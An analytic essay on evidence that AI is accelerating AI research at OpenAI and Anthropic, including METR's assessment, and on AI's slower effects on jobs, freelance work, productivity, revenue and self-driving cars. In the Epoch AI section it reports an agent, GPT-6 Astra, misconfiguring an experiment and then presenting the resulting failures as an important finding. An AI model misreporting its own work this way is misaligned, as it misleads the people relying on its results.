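One detail in the September post counts against Patel's view of on-the-job knowledge. OpenAI's staff say agents are excellent at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems, which no outsider would know. Fewer researchers were asking for help in one of the main internal support channels, and a team that used to hold office hours for them had stopped. This knowledge is mostly in code, logs and documents that an agent can read. Patel had already said that programming was the easy case for this reason, but the example shows that knowledge specific to one company is not always hard for AI to use.

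In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such an agent could still finish fewer than half of half-day tasks without help, in which case it would need close supervision. METR's tests also found that an agent can complete some tasks of several days and still fail at many short ones.

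### How far real work lags behind benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with benchmark trends. In the company data, the tasks agents could finish at an 80% success rate were tens of times shorter than expected from those trends.

A rough check against OpenAI's November figure suggests that Naam's "tens of times" is plausible. The figure was 46% for tasks that take two to four hours, a range whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 2.8 hours. If agents finish 46% of 2.8-hour tasks, they should finish half of the tasks that take a little over two hours, under either Ord's half-life model or METR's flatter curve for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's tests put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at around a working week, or 40 hours, which is 16 to 18 times longer. At 80% the gap is probably wider, because real work mixes easy and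 hard tasks, which lowers the 80% horizon more than the 50% one.

One objection to this comparison concerns the index, the combined benchmark score that a forecaster extrapolates from. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* discusses two indexes that give different results. Claude Mythos seemed to be on trend on Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's own version it represented about six months of progress in only 2.2 months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics. A reader of Todd's article replied that both charts used the same Anthropic scores, which Naam had converted to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with other companies' models.

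Whoever is right, the choice of index matters too little to explain Naam's gap. At METR's recent rate, the extra 3.8 months of progress equal about one doubling of the time horizon. A gap of tens of times would require four or five such disagreements, all in the same direction.

Another objection is that Anthropic's models might do better in real work than OpenAI's and Google's, in which case Naam's data would not describe the whole industry. This may be true, but most of the gap remains in the rough check above, which compares OpenAI's internal results with METR's result for an OpenAI model. Some of the remaining gap could come from researchers using older or cheaper models than Astra.

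The objection about impossible tasks is much stronger, at least for 80% horizons. METR chooses tasks that people can do, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to reproduce a result that was never real. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On the curve for Opus 4.6, that cuts the 80% horizon to a tenth of its length. If 20% are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. The 50% horizon changes much less. With 15% of tasks impossible, OpenAI's agents would have completed 54% of the possible ones, and the gap with METR's figure would still be about elevenfold.

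METR and OpenAI may also be measuring different things. METR's times are for people new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates are for an experienced member of the team, who might work four times as fast, an 18-fold gap shrinks to between four- and fivefold. The difference in speed between newcomers and experienced staff comes from the on-the-job learning that Patel stresses.

A gap this size matters less if agents are also improving quickly at real work. On METR's type of curve, going from 23% to 46% between March and November means the horizon doubled about every three months, and OpenAI's researchers would have agents with a 40-hour horizon in a little over a year. Under the half-life model, the same figures give a doubling time of almost nine months, and agents would reach that horizon in about three years. Both estimates support a forecast of disappointing results for about the next year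 much better than a forecast of disappointing results for a decade.

### Why more activity doesn't mean as much more discovery

The companies also publish figures on how heavily researchers use AI. At OpenAI in mid-August, the median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used over $7,000. By November, the heaviest users had reached $23,000. OpenAI's research agents together ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked.

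*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures running time, not discoveries or productivity. An agent that runs all night without making progress adds as much to the total as one that finds an improvement in the same time.

The amount of code has grown even faster. According to Infobae's account of Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic had earlier reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024.

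METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated what the eightfold rise implied for a researcher's total output. He calculates that if each line is as good as before, coding agents alone more than doubled that output under every standard economic model he considered, though others at METR disagree.

Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the amount of each. An eightfold rise in code then means either that researchers can use extra code in place of other work, or that much of the code has little value. In the middle case that economists often assume, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, total output would rise by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

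The assumption about quality is the weak point. One reply to Kwa's note suggested that easier coding lets people test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Applying the same formula to a 45-fold rise gives 6.7 times as much research output per person, far more than any estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Either most of the new code is less valuable than the old, or something other than researchers' output, such as computing power, is limiting progress, and probably both are true.

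Counting experiments has a similar problem. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since records began in January 2025, but the company notes that its computing power also grew a lot over that time. The extra experiments may also be less promising than the ones researchers would have run anyway. For example, a team that tests its ten best ideas, each with a 10% chance of working, can expect one success. If agents let it test 40 more ideas with a 1% chance each, it runs five times as many experiments but can expect only 1.4 times as many successes.

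In August, OpenAI introduced security rules that limited work on Astra, and the computing power assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used the freed chips for work on other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If this is typical, OpenAI has a queue of worthwhile experiments waiting for chips, and agents that think of more experiments will partly just lengthen it.

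### The share of research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading work involves more than writing code, so this estimate is closer to what the forecast is about. But Anthropic's own models rated the work from company records, and people still supervised the work that counted as led by Claude. Such ratings could easily overstate the contribution of the agent that wrote the final version and understate that of the person who had the idea.

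OpenAI's records give some reason for caution about the word "led". In its September breakdown of what agents do, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. The companies may differ, but they may also draw the line between leading and helping in different places.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it implies only a modest speedup. If Claude took over 26% of the work and people spent no time on it, they could do 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as much work as before. To reach 1.7 times, they would also have to be 26% faster at everything else, which seems quite possible with AI help. The true speedup could be smaller, since people might not have bothered with some of the work Claude leads if they had to do it themselves.

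The rise from under 1% in six months is more striking than the level. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's data to Claude leading the research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. But agents take over the easiest work first, so a fast start doesn't show how long the rest will take. Complex inference code, where OpenAI's failure rate was 75%, is an example of what might be left.

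### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from outsiders. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment except free tokens.

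Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the limits of this access. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked nor got to try unreleased models. But METR did get those models' scores and the dates when most employees could start using them. This matters because a model can help with research for months before its public release, or without ever being released.

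In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reported that most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate was about 1.7 before the newest internal models were added, according to Mowshowitz, and adding them makes a lasting speedup look more likely than a single jump.

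The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The scale is also uncertain, because a point on the index has no natural size. Comparing a gain from 150 to 160 with one from 110 to 120 requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these choices fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

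When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores showed, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If Anthropic had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, some of its later acceleration was catching up. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to the industry, though the higher one may still be right for Anthropic. Even one company doubling its pace could start a rapid phase, since rivals tend to copy one another.

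AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI agents could do little research then, so a new training method was evidently enough to nearly double the pace. METR's comparison period already includes most of that gain.

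### From a doubled pace to AI's contribution

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the new acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

If AI causes 80% of the 0.9 increase from 1 to 1.9, it adds 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the causes multiply each other instead of adding, the answer is 1.9 to the power of 0.8, also about 1.7. The next table applies the 80% guess to METR's other estimates.

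| Estimate | Overall pace | Pace with AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| All developers included | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Highest of the alternative analyses | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The 80% is a guess, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. But Anthropic was already growing quickly during the comparison period, so in the usual growth models, hiring could explain a faster pace now only if it had sped up. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.4 or 1.45 instead of 1.7.

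These figures compare the present with 2024 and 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI, so the effect compared with having no AI at all would be a little larger.

Anthropic's employees perceive a far bigger speedup. Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October on Slack, the company's messaging system, their average answer was that the best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR gave these polls little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already found the results of an Anthropic staff survey nearly useless for judging risk because of the small sample and the wording of the questions. People are also bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work.

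Both numbers could still be right. If AI makes 45% of the research process 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes 1.7 times as fast. Training runs take as long as before, and somebody still has to decide what the results mean. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. That is a gain, but most of it probably comes from ideas that had looked less promising.

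METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers saw "signs of life", or early hints that it soon might. So for now, the speed-up comes mainly from people working with AI. This fits Patel's revised forecast, in which AI speeds up research before it can learn on the job as people do.

With a steady speed-up of 1.7, ten years of research would take about six, which is faster but not explosive. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, which are a bit more than six years apart. For progress to become that fast, AI's contribution would have to keep growing with each new model, and a single estimate of the current pace can't show whether it will. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious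 bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But this finding comes from one company, and Anthropic kept the details of possible bottlenecks private.

### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

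Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it. METR's judgment should therefore shift people's views more than the public benchmark analysis alone would, but less than a result they could check.

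There are some reasons for suspicion. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also needs companies to keep giving it access. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which could make it attractive to report rapid progress. But its chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down, which gave the company a reason to understate its acceleration.

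Anthropic's public risk report in August gave a low account of how much AI was speeding up research. According to Brinsa, it described a large speed-up that fell short of doubling the pace. The private version's central estimate was only slightly under 2 times the old pace. Anthropic suspected that this was too high, but allowed that the true figure might be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published that view in November, nearly four months after the date it concerned, and a company working at twice the old pace makes nearly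 eight months of progress in that time.

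## Trials and records of AI at work and in the economy

AI may have made research at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, but no comparable speedup has appeared in the wider economy. Patel thinks the models still lack important abilities, and if so, AI's economic effect could arrive suddenly once developers add them. But even much better models will take decades to have their full effect if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that firms need years to reorganise around a new technology.

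### Immigrants and electric motors

Patel relies mainly on Steven Byrnes's comparison of AGI with skilled immigrants, who find useful work without anyone redesigning the economy for them. The comparison slightly understates the delays immigrants face, since a foreign doctor may need years to get a licence and a new engineer takes months to become fully productive. But these delays are far shorter than the decades some technologies have needed.

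The best-known case of slow adoption is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

A steam-powered factory had one engine that turned overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Early adopters of electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in light single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. Many owners put this off for as long as their old buildings were usable. Productivity growth in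 manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and the spread of electric motors statistically accounts for about half of that difference.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why such a period can look like failure in official statistics. Suppose 100 people produce 100 units of output, and their firm moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten are developing valuable procedures and skills, but the statistics mostly don't count these as output. If the redesign later lets all 100 people produce 130 units, measured productivity rises by 44%, although the true gain is 30%.

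This explains how a useful technology could disappoint at first, but the early figures for a useless one would look the same.

AI that can do everything an employee can is like the immigrant, who can do a whole job without the employer having to change anything. Byrnes's argument is strong for this kind of AI, which is the kind Patel applies it to. AI that can do 60% of a job is more like the motor, which does one part of production and forces the owner to rearrange everything else around it. Somebody has to split up the job, hand work back and forth and check the results. Missing abilities are therefore one cause of slow adoption, because they make this reorganising necessary.

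Researchers can partly separate the two explanations by testing AI where nothing stands in the way of using it.

### Programmers with and without AI

In the first half of 2025, METR tested how AI affected software developers' speed. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

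These developers had the tools and permission to use them, so slow adoption can't explain the result. However, an expert working on familiar code is about the hardest person for AI to help, because the expert has spent years learning the project on the job and the model starts with no knowledge of it.

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the results of both.

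| Developers | Average change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same people, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither later result clearly differs from zero. METR thinks these figures probably understate how much AI helped, because by then many developers did not want to work without it. Some declined to take part, and lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably kept others away. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take a person 20. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

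Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can change its result a lot. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks a developer submits, but the developer normally spends a tenth of their working hours on tasks like the 20-hour one, which the trial leaves out. If AI cuts the time for those by 90%, the overall saving is about 12.6%, or about three times what the trial would measure.

Agents also made working time harder to measure. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on something else while waiting can't easily say how long the first task took. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, or fixed tasks that developers can't choose.

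Surveys are easier to run than trials but less reliable. METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools in May 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates for the increase in the value of their work, at 1.4 to 2 times. They estimated that this increase was 1.3 times in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so the two results could both be right, but the developers in the trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. METR's own staff, who knew about that mistake, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

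Programmers seem to have adopted AI quickly once it became capable enough. It slowed experts down in early 2025, but within about a year many developers wouldn't give it up even if paid to. This fits Patel's view better than it fits the history of electrification, though programmers are unusually willing to try new software and can usually test what it produces.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests a much wider range of work. Freelancers on Upwork supplied real commissioned projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and audio, and the index's designers kept 240. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with what the professional delivered, and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a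 professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects. With 240 projects, the 95% interval around the newer score runs from about 11% to 20%, so chance alone can't explain the difference. Scale AI's rankings include no results for GPT-6 or later models.

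Part of the increase came from a better setup. Agents originally had $30 to spend on each project, while Fable 5 had up to $150, a day to work, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Anyone hiring an AI could use the same setup, so the gain is real, but the model itself improved by less than the difference between the two scores. Greenblatt's point about missing product engineering also applies here.

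The remaining failures are mostly failures of ability, since no regulator, cautious manager or old computer system kept the agents from doing the work. At launch, evaluators found 46% of the failed results amateurish and 36% incomplete, and some were both. Newer models produce work that looks better but still has serious flaws. When a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator along with a malformed, untextured 3D model. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models had, but gave it crude prongs that a jeweller would not accept.

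Most of these failures have little to do with learning on the job, because the freelancer also had to start from a written brief. The index's results therefore support Greenblatt's view that models have several weaknesses more than they support Patel's emphasis on one. The index leaves out work with direct client contact, such as tutoring, and work that takes a long time to evaluate. Current agents would presumably do even worse on such work.

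The cost per success explains why clients have not rushed to use an agent that succeeds 15.8% of the time. The agent needs an average of more than six attempts for each success. At $150 per attempt, that comes to about $950 per accepted project, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. Many attempts cost less than the $150 limit, so the true cost of running the agent is lower, but somebody also has to find the good result among five bad ones. At a 60% success rate, the same agent would cost $250 per accepted project. A client might therefore ignore several years of progress and then switch quickly.

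AI can't yet check the work either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then estimated GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, whereas humans had put it at 6.25%. To assess the bathroom project properly, the judge has to open the 3D file and look around, which takes the same computer skills that the agents lack.

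On the index, agents did no worse on projects that took people longer, and sometimes did slightly better. They could finish some digital art and coding tasks in minutes rather than the hours a person would need, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. METR's time-horizon method works well for programming, but a single task length doesn't describe how far AI has progressed in remote work in general.

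Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expected scores on the index to rise with AI's real usefulness. But they noted that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean AI could do all the work of a profession.

### Trying to replace staff at Epoch AI

Epoch AI ran a test closer to a job, giving six models 11 tasks based on its own staff's work, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

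In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting on average 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. But Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision if an employee had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave other models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, whereas an experienced researcher would probably have suspected the setup first.

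The time saved by AI work that meets 65% of a task's requirements depends on which requirements it misses. If a task takes an employee ten hours, checking the AI's version takes one, and the missing 35% would take 3.5, the employee finishes in 4.5 hours. But if the AI has done only the easy parts and the rest would take eight hours, the employee saves just one hour. Epoch's tests suggest that the second case is often more realistic, since models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

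Once Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first try, Epoch dropped that task from the test and began to partly automate the work, without needing to rebuild anything. Epoch is a small organisation full of AI enthusiasts, so a bank or a hospital would take longer, but the example fits Patel's account well.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models, but none of the six met the standard for an employee. Even a model that met this standard would not necessarily replace an employee. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

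### Patel's revenue yardstick

In December 2025 Patel proposed judging AI's ability by how much firms spend on it. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so if AI could do their work, firms would spend trillions on it. AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude lower, which Patel took as proof that the models were nowhere near as capable as people.

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing provide newer figures for the comparison. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.95 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026). The next table compares quarterly revenue, multiplied by four, with Erdil's estimate of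 $20 trillion a year for remote work and with $50 trillion, a higher reading of "tens of trillions".

| | Revenue per year | Wages of $20 trillion are larger by | Wages of $50 trillion are larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 | $5.5 billion | 3,600 times | 9,000 times |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 295 times | 740 times |
| The whole industry, if it earned three times as much as Anthropic | $203 billion | 98 times | 246 times |

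Patel's gap of four orders of magnitude roughly fits Anthropic alone in 2025, but not the whole industry, which by Erdil's estimate earned about a thousandth of remote workers' wages. By late 2026 the gap was about two and a half orders of magnitude for Anthropic and probably closer to two for the industry. These gaps are still very large, but the one for Anthropic, the company with the best records, narrowed by a factor of 12 in one year.

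Such fast growth is hard to explain if firms always need decades to adopt a technology. Factory motors took about 20 years to go from 5% to 50% of mechanical power, a tenfold increase. But some of Anthropic's growth may be business taken from rivals, and it can't continue at this rate for long. Even if revenue only doubled every year from now on, it would reach $20 trillion in about eight years.

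Revenue is also a poor measure of ability when prices fall. A model that does $100,000 worth of work for $10,000 adds only $10,000 to revenue, and competition could push the price down toward the cost of computing. At a tenth of the human price, Anthropic's $68 billion would represent $680 billion worth of work, or 3.4% of all remote work. At a hundredth of the human price, it would represent a third of all remote work, which is inconsistent with employment figures. Low prices could therefore plausibly explain one of the missing orders of magnitude, but not the whole gap.

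Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI gives American consumers $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what they spend on it. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Such estimates depend heavily on how researchers ask people what a free product is worth to them.

Revenue also overstates useful work for other reasons. Customers pay for tokens whether or not the agent succeeds, and firms may be buying many of them to experiment. Prices may also have to rise. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic returned to an operating loss that quarter.

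A large rise in AI revenue is good evidence that AI has become more useful, but the remaining gap between that revenue and wages is much weaker evidence of how much AI still has to improve. If AI could do all remote work and three companies sold it at cost, their revenue could still be far below the wages once paid for that work.

### Adoption, productivity and jobs

Stanford HAI reports that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, with nearly 53% of people using it within three years of its launch. But people can try a chatbot without their company reorganising how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey that found 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

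Survey estimates of how many firms use AI depend on which firms are counted and how the question is worded. In a McKinsey survey, 78% of organisations said they used AI in 2024, while the US Census Bureau found in mid-2025 that about 9% of firms used it to produce goods or services. The Census Bureau counts every small business, and its question was stricter. A company where one person drafts emails with AI could count as an adopter in McKinsey's survey but not in the Census Bureau's.

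This question doesn't affect productivity statistics, because they measure only results. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reported that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years and close to the average since the Second World War.

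A moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in this figure. Suppose AI use rose from 3.5% to 10% of working hours over two years, and people got a quarter more done in those hours. This would add about 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which often changes by more than that for ordinary economic reasons. If the J-curve applies, the official figure also leaves out some of what firms are building. The data do rule out that AI has already doubled the productivity of typical office workers, as some say it has for them, because a change that big would be obvious.

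Layoffs seem easier to attribute because companies give reasons for them. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites Challenger, Gray & Christmas's count of more than 100,000 in the first half of 2026. That is about 17,000 a month, or 1% of the roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals in a typical American month.

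Goldman Sachs's count of AI layoffs includes only cuts that firms attributed to AI in regulatory filings. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since this sounds better to investors than falling sales. It may also replace people with AI without saying so, or stop hiring, which involves no layoffs. The AI boom also creates work. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend, more than all the layoffs in its count. But those jobs depend on investment in AI and would exist even if the models turned out to be useless.

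Call centres offer a better test because chatbots have been answering customers for years. Revelio Labs (2026) found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries as AI chatbots spread. Moving work abroad could explain the losses in rich countries, but not the fall in the world total. Better websites and apps could explain some of the worldwide fall, and Revelio Labs can't separate their effect from AI's.

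A fall of about 2% a year is small for a job that many people expected AI to take over first. Call-centre staff quit so often that firms could shrink much faster by not replacing them. In the Philippines, the industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026). Either chatbots still can't handle most of the calls that reach a person, or companies are slow to try them on those calls, and employment figures alone can't show which.

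AI should affect freelancers early, because clients can stop hiring them without laying anyone off. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand was moving between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, and growth in AI-related projects doesn't show whether freelancers as a whole have gained or lost work. But the findings fit AI's low success rates on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects also come from Upwork freelancers.

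### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the longest-running attempt to have AI take over a whole job. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

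The main difficulty in self-driving has been making cars reliable enough, rather than getting them to handle ordinary driving. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving work, told Patel in October 2025 that he had taken a nearly perfect ride in one of Google's cars about a decade earlier. He described progress since then as a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, so going from 90% to 99% takes as much as going from 99% to 99.9%.

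Many of the hard cases for self-driving cars are individually rare. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the software kept reclassifying her and that its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Human drivers don't need special training to recognize and respond to someone crossing there.

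Proving that a self-driving car is safe also takes a lot of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. This would take a hundred cars, driving day and night, about 12 years. Better software would not shorten this much, so there would have been some delay even if the cars had been excellent from the start.

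Waymo's robotaxi service grew quickly once the cars worked. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Over that distance, a situation that an average driver meets once in 50 years would have come up about 450 times, and every car can benefit from what one car encounters. This resembles Patel's idea of many copies pooling their experience, except that engineers do the pooling and it is slower.

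Rare situations still cause trouble for driverless cars. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year but continued its service on city streets.

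This history gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Until about 2020, the main obstacle was the cars' ability, and more demand from customers would not have helped. Since then, Waymo has also had to build its fleet, prepare each new city and satisfy regulators, which takes time even though people are happy to ride. The freeway ban involved both obstacles, because a gap in the cars' abilities led a regulator to act.

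The rapid phase has also changed the economy less than it has changed Waymo. Waymo's half a million rides a week come to about 71,000 a day, while Uber handled around 38 million trips and deliveries a day worldwide in late 2025. Waymo would have to double its rides about nine times to match that.

Office agents should spread faster than self-driving cars, since a company can copy software without building vehicles, and most of the agents' mistakes don't endanger anyone. Where mistakes do serious harm, as in medicine, customers and regulators will probably want a long safety record before they let an agent work alone. Better models could improve that record but can't do much to shorten the time it takes to collect.

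## How dated forecasts have fared

Sergey Brin and Elon Musk gave dates for self-driving cars, so anyone could check a few years later that they had been too optimistic. Many forecasts about language models have dates too, but they are easy to score unfairly. One forecaster may use "agent" for a program that writes code, while another means a program that could replace an employee. A fair score requires the exact wording, the date of the forecast, the probability the forecaster gave, and a deadline that has passed.

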